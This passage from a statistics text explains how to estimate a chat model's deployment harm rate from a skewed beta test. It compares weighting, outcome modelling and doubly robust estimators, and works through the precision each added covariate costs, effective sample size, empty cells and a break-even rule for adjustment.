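The methods give different answers once the developer has to use a harm model or a classifier in place of full cells. Suppose 2% of the traffic is both sensitive and outside English, but only 5 of the 10,000 test conversations are, so each of the five has a weight of 40. If the harm rate in that cell is 3.9%, there is an 82% chance that none of the five is harmful, and the weighted estimate then leaves out about 0.08 percentage points of harm. If one is harmful, it adds 0.4 points, which is more than the whole deployment rate in the running example. The harm model's estimate for the cell would barely change in either case. It would contribute about 0.08 points, which is correct if language has the same effect on every topic but 0.12 points too low if the cell's true rate is 10%.

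Weighting also depends on a modelling assumption, because the classifier can be wrong. In the earlier example, sensitive topics and languages other than English were each as common in the test as in the traffic, but they coincided less often in the test. A logistic classifier with one term for topic and one for language would detect no difference between the samples, so it would give every conversation a weight of 1 and leave the estimate at 0.20%, when the true rate is 0.49%. The classifier also needs a term for the combination of topic and language.

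When harms are rare, the classifier has more data to learn from than the harm model does. In the running example, the classifier learns from 30,000 conversations whose origin is known, while the harm model has only 86 harmful conversations to show what predicts harm. Degtiar and Rose add that one set of weights can serve several outcomes. A developer could use the same weights for self-harm, harassment and hate, but would need a separate harm model for each. The usual argument for modelling is that it gives more precise estimates. In the simulations by Webster-Clark and colleagues, both methods gave the same average estimate, but adjusting for an unnecessary shifted covariate reduced precision less for the outcome model than for weighting.

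### Combining a harm model with weights

A doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts with the harm model's average prediction for the traffic and adds a weighted average of that model's errors in the test:

doubly robust rate = (1/m) Σ g(x_j) + (1/n) Σ w(x_i) × [y_i − g(x_i)],

where the first sum runs over the traffic and the second over the test. With normalised weights, the sum of the weights replaces n in the second term.

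Suppose the harm model ignores topic and predicts 0.86% for every conversation, so its average prediction for the traffic is also 0.86%. In the test, it is 1.14 points too low on sensitive topics and 0.76 points too high on everything else. Correct weights give these two groups 10% and 90% of the total weight, so the correction is 0.114 − 0.684 = −0.57 points, and the estimate is 0.29%. If instead the harm model is correct but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the average prediction for the traffic is already 0.29%. The model's errors in the test average out to zero, so the estimate stays at the correct 0.29%.

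In large samples, the bias is

bias = Σ [p_T(x) − w(x) p_R(x)] × [g(x) − h(x)].

The bracket containing the weights is zero everywhere if the weights are correct, and the bracket containing g(x) is zero everywhere if the harm model is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. For example, if the weights imply that 12% of traffic is on sensitive topics when the true share is 10%, and the harm model predicts a rate of 1.8% for those topics when the true rate is 2%, weighting alone gives 0.328%, modelling alone gives 0.270%, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.294%.

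This protection covers only errors in the harm model or the classifier. If exchangeability or positivity fails, or if the traffic sample has the wrong mix, all three estimates can be wrong.

Dahabreh and colleagues compared the estimators in 100,000 simulated trials for each of several sample sizes. Three covariates affected both who joined the trial and how they fared, and every model they fitted had the correct form. The table shows the results for estimating a treatment effect when about 200 of 2,000 people joined. The last column is the squared bias plus the variance.

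| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result without adjustment | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Weighting, not normalised | 0.00 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| Weighting, normalised | 0.06 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Outcome model | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Doubly robust, normalised | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both weighting estimators removed nearly all the bias but still had a larger total error than no adjustment. But when about 1,000 of the 2,000 people were in the trial, normalised weighting had a lower mean squared error than no adjustment (0.25 against 0.45).

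The outcome model did best, but it had the correct form, which a developer can't count on. The doubly robust estimator came close because the covariates explained most of the variation in the outcome, so subtracting the predictions removed most of the noise before weighting. This would not happen with rare harms. Even on sensitive topics, 98% of responses are harmless, and topic explains only about 1% of the variation in harm in the beta test, so a doubly robust estimate of a harm rate would be hardly more precise than a weighted one. Dahabreh and colleagues also caution that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary widely, a doubly robust estimator can do worse than that outcome model alone. In the cell with five conversations, a single harmful response would still add almost 0.4 points through the correction term.

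A developer can compute all three estimates and compare them. Dahabreh and colleagues did this for a heart surgery trial, with data on 731 patients who agreed to randomisation and 955 who declined. The ten-year risk of death after surgery was 17.4% in the trial. For the patients who declined, the estimated risk was 18.9% with an outcome model, 18.2% with weighting and 18.7% with the doubly robust estimators. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that the findings didn't depend on their choice of model. All the estimates assume exchangeability, so their agreement is not evidence that it holds.

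### When weighting makes the estimate more precise

In the running example, adjusting for topic removes the 0.57-percentage-point bias and reduces the standard error from 0.092 to 0.043 points. The 95% confidence interval becomes roughly 0.21% to 0.37%, which contains the true rate.

Colnet and colleagues dispute the common belief that a reweighted trial is always noisier than the original. Their large-sample formula, applied to a harm rate, is

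variance ≈ (1/n) Σ [p_T(x)² / p_R(x)] × h(x)[1 − h(x)].

The factor h(x)[1 − h(x)] is the variance of a single conversation's outcome in cell x. It is about 0.02 for sensitive topics and 0.001 for everything else. Sensitive conversations are also heavily over-represented in the beta test, so they produce 92% of the raw rate's variance. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so a weight of 0.25 cuts their contribution to a sixteenth. The weight of 1.5 on other topics multiplies their contribution by 2.25, but that contribution was small to begin with, so the overall variance falls by 78%.

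Colnet and colleagues demonstrated the effect with patient characteristics from CRASH-3, a trial of a drug for brain injury, and from a French registry of trauma patients. They simulated outcomes that varied more for patients who got treatment late, who were more common in the trial than in the registry. With 500 trial patients, the reweighted estimate varied about as much as the unweighted one. For harm rates, this pattern arises without being simulated. The noise h(1 − h) rises with the harm rate h as long as h is below 50%, so a test with too many high-risk conversations also has too many noisy ones.

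Part of the improvement comes from estimating a smaller number. As a share of the rate, the standard error rises from 11% (for a rate of 0.86%) to 15% (for a rate of 0.29%). The standard error of 0.043 points also leaves out uncertainty in the traffic's topic shares. Estimating those shares from m conversations adds the variance of h(x) across the traffic, divided by m, to the squared standard error. With 20,000 traffic conversations this makes no visible difference, but with 500 the standard error would rise to 0.050 points.

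The effect reverses when the test has too few of the noisy conversations. Suppose the beta testers are lawyers drafting contracts, and only 1% of their 10,000 conversations are on sensitive topics. Those 100 conversations would each get a weight of 10, and adjusting for topic would raise the standard error from 0.034 to 0.14 percentage points.

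## How much precision does each added covariate cost?

Adjusting for topic makes the estimate in the running example more precise, but adjusting for most covariates does not. If a covariate's distribution differs between testing and deployment but the covariate is unrelated to harm, adjusting for it makes the estimate less precise. Adjusting for several such covariates makes the variance many times larger.

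### Deriving the variance

The large-sample variance of the adjusted rate comes from adding up the noise in each cell. Assume the traffic sample is large enough to treat its shares, p_T(x), as exact. A single outcome in cell x has variance h(x)[1 − h(x)], so the harm rate observed in the cell's n_x test conversations has that variance divided by n_x. Multiplying the rate by p_T(x) multiplies its variance by p_T(x)². Different cells contain different conversations, so their variances add up:

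variance = Σ p_T(x)² × h(x)[1 − h(x)] / n_x.

In a large test, n_x is close to n × p_R(x), which gives

variance ≈ (1/n) Σ [p_T(x)²/p_R(x)] × h(x)[1 − h(x)].

A cell therefore adds most to the estimate's variance when it is common in the traffic, rare in the test and has noisy outcomes. With topic as the only covariate, the standard error in the running example is 0.043 percentage points.

Colnet and colleagues prove the equivalent limit for treatment effects. They also show that in a trial of any size, the variance is at most about twice the large-sample value, plus a term for empty cells that shrinks exponentially as the trial grows.

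### A covariate that has nothing to do with harm

Suppose the paying customers in the running example are programmers with developer accounts. On every topic, they account for 80% of the conversations in the beta test and 20% of those in the traffic, and their harm rate is the same as everyone else's.

Adjusting for account type as well as topic turns two cells into four. Account type, V, is independent of topic, so p_T(x, v) = p_T(x)p_T(v) and p_R(x, v) = p_R(x)p_R(v). It doesn't predict harm, so h(x, v) = h(x). The sum in the variance formula then splits into two factors:

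new variance = [Σ p_T(v)²/p_R(v)] × old variance.

The factor in brackets is the variance multiplier, F. For account type, F = 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 = 3.25, so the standard error rises by a factor of √3.25, or 1.80. The formula is Corollary 4 in Colnet and colleagues, who state it for covariates that don't modify a treatment's effect. Their proof also requires the outcome noise to be the same at every value of V. This holds automatically when the harm rate h(x) doesn't depend on V, because the noise variance is h(x)[1 − h(x)].

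F is the average squared weight in the test. Since the weights average 1, F equals 1 plus their variance, and it exceeds 1 whenever the covariate is shifted. For a yes/no covariate with share r in the test and t in the traffic, it simplifies to

F = 1 + (t − r)² / [r(1 − r)].

| Share in test | Share in traffic | F | Standard error multiplied by | F for five such covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
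| 60% | 40% | 1.17 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.76 | 1.33 | 17 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.25 | 1.80 | 363 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.11 | 2.85 | 35,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.78 | 1.67 | 165 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.64 | 1.28 | 12 |

Weighting for small shifts between testing and deployment loses little precision, even when there are many of them. The loss also depends on the direction of the shift. More precision is lost when a feature appears in 90% of test conversations and 50% of deployment conversations than when it goes from 50% to 90%, because a test with the feature in 90% of its conversations has few without it, and each of those needs a large weight.

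The last column comes from repeating the same argument. If several covariates are independent of one another and unrelated to harm, their factors multiply. Suppose the developer also adjusts for whether the user is on a desktop computer and whether the account is more than a year old, and that both groups have the same 80% and 20% shares as developer accounts.

| Adjusted for | Variance multiplier | Standard error | Test size needed to get back to 0.043 points |
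|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 0.043 points | 10,000 |
| Topic and account type | 3.25 | 0.077 points | 32,500 |
| Topic and two such covariates | 10.6 | 0.139 points | 106,000 |
| Topic and all three | 34.3 | 0.251 points | 343,000 |

None of the three removes any bias, yet together they make the standard error nearly as large as the 0.29% rate itself.

The reason is that only 80 of the 10,000 beta conversations represent 51% of the traffic. These 80 come from phone users with newer accounts and no developer account. About 48 of them are on ordinary topics, and each of those has a weight of 96, so a single harmful one adds almost a full percentage point to the estimate. There is only about a 5% chance that one of the 48 is harmful, so the estimate is usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

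Those 48 conversations also account for about 70% of the variance. When none of them is harmful, a standard error calculated from the test data misses most of the uncertainty. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) warns that the observed variance can mislead in this way when it is used to judge whether a weighted estimate has converged.

These figures depend on the covariates being independent. In general, how much a covariate reduces precision depends on how much its distribution differs between the beta test and the traffic within each topic. If sensitive conversations came mostly from phones, the beta test and the traffic would have different shares of phone users overall, but the shares within each topic could be the same. Adjusting for device after topic would then not reduce precision in a large test. Similarly, adjusting for two covariates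 that nearly duplicate each other reduces precision little more than adjusting for one.

### The cost in a simulation

Webster-Clark and colleagues simulated 20,000 trials of 10,000 people, each with a separate target population of the same size. Of the six independent yes/no covariates, three applied to 20% of the trial and 80% of the target, and the other three applied to half of each. One of the first three modified the treatment's effect, and adjusting for it alone moved the estimated effect from 17 percentage points to the correct 23.

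Weighting for that covariate alone gave a standard error of 1.74 points. Adding a shifted covariate unrelated to the outcome raised it to 3.13 points, an increase of 80%, which matches the factor of √3.25, or 1.80, that the formula predicts. With an outcome model instead of weights, the standard error rose from 1.76 to 2.24 points, an increase of only 27%.

The difference comes from how the outcome model uses the covariates. It had one coefficient per covariate and no terms for combinations of covariates. To predict the target's average, such a model starts from the trial's average and moves along each covariate by the size of the shift. The errors in the coefficients then add up instead of multiplying:

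multiplier for an additive model = 1 + Σ (t_j − r_j)² / [r_j(1 − r_j)].

Each covariate with an 80-to-20 or 20-to-80 shift adds 2.25 to the multiplier, which is 3.25 with the necessary covariate alone and 5.5 with the unnecessary one included. Adding the unnecessary covariate should therefore raise the standard error by a factor of √(5.5/3.25), or 1.30, close to the 1.27 in the simulation. Under weighting, it raises the multiplier from 3.25 to 10.6.

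With only one covariate, there are no combinations, so outcome modelling loses about as much precision as weighting. When the unnecessary covariate was the only one in the adjustment, the standard error rose by 80% under weighting and by 77% under outcome modelling. With two or more covariates, outcome modelling's advantage in precision depends on the assumption that their effects on the outcome add up, which was true of the simulated data. A model with a separate term for every combination of covariate values would be equivalent to using cells and would lose as much precision as weighting.

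Webster-Clark and colleagues also tried a shifted covariate that predicted the outcome but didn't modify the treatment's effect. Weighting for it increased imprecision slightly more, by 82%. A harm rate usually has to be adjusted for such covariates, so part of this loss of precision is unavoidable.

### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians often summarise the cost of unequal weights with a formula from Leslie Kish:

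effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one conversation has all the weight, to n, when all the weights are equal. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that it is approximately n divided by the average squared weight, which is n/F when F covers all the covariates together. In the running example, it is about 7,300 after weighting for topic, 2,200 after adding account type, and 210 after adding all three unnecessary covariates. A random sample of 210 conversations from the traffic would probably contain one harmful conversation or none.

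Effective sample size depends only on the weights, which makes it easy to compute but sometimes misleading. Weighting for topic alone reduces it by 27%, yet the standard error falls by more than half. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, explain that Kish's formula assumes about the same variance for every observation and works well only if the weighting variable is weakly related to the outcome. Those conditions hold for account type but not for topic. Effective sample size is therefore a good guide to how much precision is lost by weighting for an irrelevant covariate, but a poor guide to whether weighting for a strong predictor of harm is worthwhile.

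The loss of precision can vary widely across published evaluations of language models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses weights to compare how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. In 120 comparisons, the median effective sample size was 90% of the actual one, and the lowest was 14%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reweights stored responses to predict how a system would perform if it generated N responses and kept the highest-scoring one. On 3,973 maths problems, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. Those weights correct for a change in how the system picks responses, not a change in users, but the arithmetic is the same.

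### When cells run empty

The variance formula assumes every cell has many test conversations. Colnet and colleagues note that with d yes/no covariates, both bias and variance depend on n/2^d, the average number of observations per cell.

Even that average is too optimistic when the covariates are shifted, because the traffic is concentrated in cells that the test rarely reaches. If each covariate has the same 80% and 20% shares as developer accounts, and topic is ignored, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly cover every cell with four covariates. With six, on average about 17% of the traffic will fall in cells with no test conversations. That figure rises to 69% with eight covariates and 94% with ten. Since empty cells add nothing to the sum, the adjusted harm rate with ten covariates would typically be a small fraction of the true one. Normalising the weights would remove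 that error, but only by assuming that the rest of the traffic has the same harm rate as the covered 6%.

A classifier with one term per covariate avoids some of this trouble because it can assign weights without filling every cell. Even with perfectly accurate weights, though, the test has to reach a certain size. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the average logarithm of the weight across the traffic:

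D = Σ p_T(x) × log[p_T(x)/p_R(x)].

A sample much larger than e^D is enough for an accurate estimate. If the sample is much smaller than e^D, the weights will probably average much less than 1, because the conversations that would have had the largest weights are missing from the sample.

For account type, D = 0.2 × log 0.25 + 0.8 × log 4 = 0.83, and e^0.83 is 2.30. Divergences of independent covariates add, so each further covariate of this kind multiplies the required sample by 2.30. The variance gives a larger factor, 3.25, because it depends heavily on rare samples with enormous errors. Ten such covariates would require about 4,100 conversations by the divergence measure, while F would be about 130,000. The threshold of 4,100 is only approximate, because with ten covariates the weights typically vary across the traffic by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Even 10,000 conversations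 might well not be enough.

Exponential growth in the required sample is hard to avoid under either criterion, and the choice between them sometimes makes little difference. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) applied both to simulations of rare physical events and found that the required sample grew at the same rate.

Rare harms need a stricter standard, because an error of 0.2 percentage points is small in absolute terms but more than two-thirds of a 0.29% rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for accuracy relative to the rate, which replaces the distribution of all traffic with the distribution of the harmful conversations in it. In the running example, the threshold is about 150 conversations when topic is the only covariate, while a random sample of the traffic would need about 345. The beta test needs fewer because it has more of the conversations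 in which harm occurs. Adding the three unnecessary covariates raises its threshold to about 1,800. Estimates only start to become usable at these thresholds, and a precise estimate needs many times more conversations.

### Weights from text embeddings

A developer could use text embeddings instead of choosing covariates, but embeddings may separate test conversations from ordinary traffic too well. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It could capture wording, tone and some hints of intent, which would make exchangeability more believable. However, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that a richer set of covariates also comes closer to predicting perfectly which group someone belongs to. If embeddings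 reveal which prompts came from testers, no test conversation will resemble ordinary traffic closely enough to represent it.

D'Amour and colleagues make this precise by assuming that, given the covariates, the probability of belonging to either group never falls below some minimum, such as 5%, which limits the weights. They prove that no classifier can then tell the groups apart with more than 95% accuracy, however many covariates it uses, and that the total divergence has a fixed ceiling. Each covariate adds to the divergence whatever information it provides beyond the earlier ones, so the average new information per covariate must shrink towards zero as the number of covariates grows.

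A developer can use the same idea as a quick check. Suppose an embedding-based classifier labels 99% of new traffic conversations and 1% of new test conversations as traffic. This label is a yes/no covariate with a multiplier of 98. Accurate weights based on the whole embedding must have a multiplier at least that large, so 10,000 test conversations would have an effective sample size of at most about 100. If the classifier instead labels 90% of each group correctly, the minimum multiplier is only 8.1.

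Many small shifts can add up to a large one. For normal distributions with the same spread, a formula from Sanz-Alonso and Wang reduces to F = exp(Δ²), where Δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If an embedding has 1,000 independent dimensions, each shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, then Δ² is 10 and F is about 22,000, even though the shift would be hard to notice in a plot of any one dimension. Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion is again milder, since the divergence is Δ²/2 and the threshold is only about 150 conversations. But if each dimension shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, that threshold rises to nearly 500 million.

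The dimensions of real embeddings are correlated, so these figures overstate the loss of precision if the shifts largely repeat one another. Still, weights computed from text can be extreme. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses weights that compare how likely two systems are to produce the same response. These weights ranged from 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10², and the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual one. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the paper cautions that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the systems if the data cover the target poorly.

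### Covariates that make the estimate more precise

The opposite case is a covariate that predicts harm but isn't shifted, such as language in the running example. Adjusting for it removes no bias, but it corrects for chance variation in the beta test, such as when, say, 21% of the conversations happen to be outside English instead of the usual 20%.

Corollary 5 in Colnet and colleagues gives the size of the gain for treatment effects. Applied to a harm rate, with V independent of the other covariates, it becomes

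reduction in variance = (1/n) Σ [p_T(x)²/p_R(x)] × Var[h(x, V)],

where Var[h(x, V)] is the variance of the harm rate across the values of V within cell x. (This is the version that follows from their proof; the printed corollary leaves out one factor of p_T(x)/p_R(x).)

When harms are rare, adjusting for language adds very little precision. Suppose the harm rate on every topic is ten times as high in other languages as in English, while the topic averages stay at 2% and 0.1%. Adjusting for language then reduces the variance by 1% and the standard error by 0.5%. Nearly all the noise comes from chance in which individual conversations go wrong, and even a tenfold difference between languages explains little of it.

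The simulation by Webster-Clark and colleagues shows the same thing. Under weighting, adding an unshifted effect modifier left the standard error unchanged to three decimal places. The modifier was weak. It changed the treatment's effect by 10 percentage points, which gives a variance of 0.0025, compared with about 0.93 for the noise in individual outcomes, so Corollary 5 predicts a fall of only about 0.1% in the standard error. With the outcome model, the standard error fell by 1.7%, probably because the researchers fitted the model separately to the treated and untreated groups, which also corrected for chance differences between them. An estimate of one model's harm rate has no second group, so it can't benefit in that way.

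Other studies recommend outcome predictors more strongly. Little and Vartivarian conclude that predicting the outcome is the most important property of a weighting variable, and that variables that do so tend to reduce variance even when they are related to who responds. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, tested an outcome model in three simulated settings. Including every cause of the outcome, shifted or not, gave the lowest mean squared error in all three. Among the unbiased estimates, adding only a shifted covariate unrelated to the outcome gave the highest error.

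The covariates in those simulations explained much more of the variation in the outcome than a harm predictor can. In Mehrotra and colleagues' data, a one-unit change in a cause moved the outcome by 10, while the random noise had a standard deviation of 5. Little and Vartivarian's strongest covariate explained about 80% of the variation in the outcome, whereas topic explains about 1% of the variation in harm. A developer therefore can't count on harm predictors to recover the precision lost by adding them.

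Unshifted covariates may also be hard to find. Colnet and colleagues had to invent a covariate with the same distribution in the brain-injury trial and the French registry to demonstrate the gain with those data, because every real covariate differed between the two.

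## When does adjustment add more error than it removes?

Adjusting for account type makes the estimate in the running example worse because it adds variance without removing any bias. Most real covariates are harder to judge because they do both. Comparing the two effects on the mean squared error gives a threshold for including a covariate.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an estimate has bias b₀ and variance v. Adjusting for one more covariate changes the bias to b₁ and multiplies the variance by F. The mean squared error is b₀² + v without the covariate and b₁² + Fv with it, so the covariate helps only if

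b₀² − b₁² > (F − 1)v.

The squared bias it removes has to exceed F − 1 times the variance without it. If the covariate removes all the remaining bias, B, and the variance is σ²/n, the condition becomes a minimum test size:

n > (F − 1)σ²/B².

Because the bias, B, is squared, halving it quadruples the number of conversations needed before adjustment removes more error than it adds. For account type, F is 3.25, so the bias would have to exceed √2.25, or 1.5, times the standard error for adjustment to help. After adjustment for topic, the standard error is 0.043 percentage points, so the threshold is 0.064 points.

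Adjustment can increase squared bias. If role-play makes the estimate 0.08 points too high and some other covariate makes it 0.08 points too low, the two errors cancel, and adjusting for only one creates a bias of 0.08 points. Little and Vartivarian warn that weighting can move survey estimates further from the truth in this way.

The rule also assumes that the covariate has little effect on how noisy the outcomes are, which isn't true of topic. Adjusting for topic removes the bias and also reduces the variance by 78%, so it helps at any test size that leaves enough conversations in each cell.

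### How many harmful conversations are enough?

For rare harms, the rule turns into a count of harmful conversations. In an unweighted test with harm rate p, σ² is p(1 − p), which is close to p. Write the bias as a share β of the rate, so that B = βp. The minimum test size is then (F − 1)/(β²p), and multiplying both sides by p gives

np > (F − 1)/β².

The left side is the number of harmful conversations the developer should expect in the test. With F = 3.25 and a bias of 20% of the rate, it has to be at least 2.25/0.04, or about 56. The table gives the number for other shifts and biases.

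| Covariate's share in test and traffic | F | Bias of 10% of the rate | Bias of 20% | Bias of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 1.17 | 17 | 4 | under 1 |
| 70% and 30% | 1.76 | 76 | 19 | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | 3.25 | 225 | 56 | 9 |
| 90% and 10% | 8.11 | 711 | 178 | 28 |

The rule doesn't depend on the total number of conversations, so a test with 20 harmful conversations in a million can support no more adjustment than a test with 20 in a thousand.

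Once the developer has weighted the test, the raw count of harmful conversations is misleading. The beta test has 86, but 80 of them are on sensitive topics and have a weight of only 0.25 each. In a random sample with k harmful conversations, the standard error is about 1/√k of the rate, so the equivalent count for a weighted test is the square of the rate divided by its standard error. After adjustment for topic, that is (0.29/0.043)², or about 46. With 46 harmful conversations, adding a covariate with F = 3.25 reduces overall error only if the bias it removes is more than 22% of the rate.

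### Errors in the running example

The next table applies the variance formula to the beta test. Each irrelevant covariate has the same shift as account type, is independent of the others and is unrelated to harm.

| Adjusted for | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.640 points | 0.577 points |
| Topic | 0.136 | 0.043 |
| Topic and one irrelevant covariate | 0.244 | 0.077 |
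| Topic and two | 0.441 | 0.139 |
| Topic and three | 0.794 | 0.251 |
| Topic and four | 1.432 | 0.453 |
| Topic and five | 2.582 | 0.817 |

Adjusting for topic alone is best at both sample sizes. With 10,000 conversations, a developer can add four useless covariates and still do better than with no adjustment, because the bias from topic is so large. Adding a fifth makes the adjusted estimate worse than the unadjusted one. With 1,000 conversations, adding a third is enough to make it worse.

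Having less error than the raw rate is a weak standard, though. A developer who ignored the test and always reported a harm rate of zero would have an error of 0.29 points, which is smaller than the adjusted estimate's error with four irrelevant covariates at n = 10,000 or with two at n = 1,000.

The formula becomes unreliable in the lower rows as the cells become empty. With three irrelevant covariates and n = 1,000, about five conversations on ordinary topics represent 46% of the traffic. Allowing for chance variation in the cell counts raises the error from 0.79 points to about 0.89.

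With five irrelevant covariates and n = 1,000, the formula gives an error of 2.58 points, roughly four times the actual error of about 0.6. On average, 48% of the traffic falls in empty cells, so the average estimate is about 0.14%, less than half the true rate. The estimate's mean squared error is slightly lower than the raw rate's, but only because the estimate is usually close to zero.

### A covariate that matters a little

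Now suppose account type does predict harm, but weakly. On every topic, the harm rate is 0.05 percentage points higher for developer accounts than for others, and the overall deployment rate is still 0.29%. Developer accounts make up 80% of the test and 20% of the traffic, so leaving out account type biases the estimate by (80% − 20%) × 0.05, or 0.03 points, about a tenth of the deployment rate.

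The minimum test size is 2.25 × 0.00184 / 0.0003², or about 46,000 conversations, where 0.00184 is the variance per conversation after adjustment for topic. With the 10,000 conversations in the beta test, adjusting for topic alone gives an error of 0.052 points, and adding account type raises it to 0.077. With 100,000 conversations, adding account type would reduce the error from 0.033 to 0.024 points.

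Account type therefore meets the usual condition for adjustment, because it predicts harm and its distribution differs between testing and deployment. The developer should still leave it out of the adjustment for a test of 10,000, since at that size it would be worth including only if the harm rates of the two kinds of account differed by more than about 0.11 points.

### What surveys show

Survey researchers have the same choice when some people don't respond. Little and Vartivarian compare a survey's plain average with one that weights respondents by cell, and split the gain from weighting into three parts:

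gain = squared bias removed + V₁ − (F − 1)σ²/n.

The last term is the same penalty as in the break-even rule, where σ² is the noise left within cells and n is the number of respondents. V₁ is the variance that weighting removes by correcting for chance differences in how many respondents fall in each cell. It tends to be positive when the cells differ in average outcome.

They tested this on simulated surveys with ten cells and an outcome that averaged about 26. The table shows the root mean squared error for samples of 400 people, about half of whom responded.

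| What the covariate predicts | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Response and outcome, both strongly | 7.02 | 1.06 |
| Outcome strongly, response weakly | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Response strongly, outcome not at all | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Response weakly, outcome not at all | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In the third row, weighting increased the error by 55%, but the cell shares imply F = 2.07, which predicts an increase of only 44%. Small cells probably explain much of the difference, since the cell with the lowest response rate had about two respondents on average. The researchers also discarded 131 of the 1,000 simulated samples in that row because they had an empty cell. They note that their formulas leave out smaller terms that would count against using many small cells.

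The gain in the second row is unlikely to carry over to rare harms, which no covariate predicts nearly as well.

In real data, weighting sometimes reduces precision without visibly changing the estimate. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, analysed 92 political survey experiments they ran through the polling company YouGov, each with 145 to 504 people. YouGov supplied weights to make the samples representative. Using them raised the standard error by 32.1% on average. The effect was statistically significant in 65 experiments (70.7%) without weights, but in only 52 (56.5%) with them. The researchers found no evidence that the weighted and unweighted effects differed.

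A 32.1% increase in the standard error corresponds to F = 1.74. With that increase, weighting removes more error than it adds only if the bias is more than 0.86 times the unweighted standard error. Biases of that size throughout the 92 experiments would probably have widened the spread of the differences between the two estimates, but the spread was about what chance would produce.

This result is weak evidence about beta tests. YouGov recruits and selects its samples to be broadly representative before any weighting, and Miratrix and colleagues regard conclusions about a population from more casual samples as "rather tenuous". They also estimated a difference between two groups, and that estimate is biased only if the treatment's effect varies with the weights. They analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which removed one likely source of such variation.

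In their simulations, weighting increased the error from 2.58 to 3.35 when the treatment's effect was the same for everyone. When the effect was strongly related to the weights, weighting reduced the total error from 8.39 to 3.91. The unweighted estimate in that case had a bias of 7.78, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 30% of the time. In a third simulation, the researchers varied the correlation between the outcomes and the variables behind the weights, and the unweighted estimate was already the worst at a correlation of 0.2.

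Volunteer samples are a closer match for beta tests, and weighting them on additional covariates has reduced bias. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, compared more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online surveys against 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports that the additional variables never raised the average margin of error by more than 0.2 points.

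By a rough calculation from those averages, the political variables reduced squared bias by about 20 squared points and increased variance by less than 0.2, with 2,000 interviews and the study's simplest weighting method. The benefit was also concentrated where the rule implies it should be. For questions about political engagement, the unweighted bias was 22.3 points. Weighting on demographic variables alone reduced it by 2.9 points, and weighting on both demographic and political variables reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finance, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse.

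The trade-off between the bias that weighting removes and the noise it adds is likely to be less favourable for rare harms. The benchmarks mostly covered common traits, so 2,000 interviews measured them precisely and nearly all of the error was bias. A harm rate estimated from a beta test with 86 harmful conversations has much more noise relative to its size.

### Should a developer include every available covariate?

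Colnet and colleagues observe that applied studies usually build weights from almost all the available covariates, for fear of missing an important one. They cite Stuart and Rhodes (2017) as recommending as many covariates as possible. They also cite Yang and colleagues (2020), who would include even variables that predict only selection, accepting some loss of precision in return for robustness. Colnet and colleagues themselves want subject experts to pick a limited set of covariates.

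Dahabreh and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend including as many predictors of the outcome as possible, but see no benefit in including variables that predict only participation. For a chat model, this would mean including topic, language and role-play but leaving out account type, unless there was reason to think account type predicted harm.

Whether additional covariates add more error than they remove also depends on where they enter the analysis. Hamaya, Suzuki and Hara (2025), in *Finite-sample bias-variance tradeoff with variables related to trial participation*, simulated trials in which ten covariates determined who took part, and used a machine-learning model to predict how much each kind of patient would benefit. Adding the ten covariates to a model that already had two reduced the error once the trial had more than about 500 participants. If the model already had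 three or more, the trial had to be much larger before adding the ten reduced the error. Using the ten covariates only to compute weights helped in almost every setting.

This is consistent with the break-even rule because Hamaya and colleagues were estimating a separate effect for each kind of patient. Most of their variance came from the number of covariates in the prediction model, so noisy weights added comparatively little. An estimate of one overall harm rate doesn't have that source of variance, so the weights can easily account for most of its variance.

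#### Bias that more data won't reveal

The main argument for including covariates is that omitting one causes an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows and that the confidence interval doesn't reflect. In Mercer and colleagues' study, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews narrowed the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

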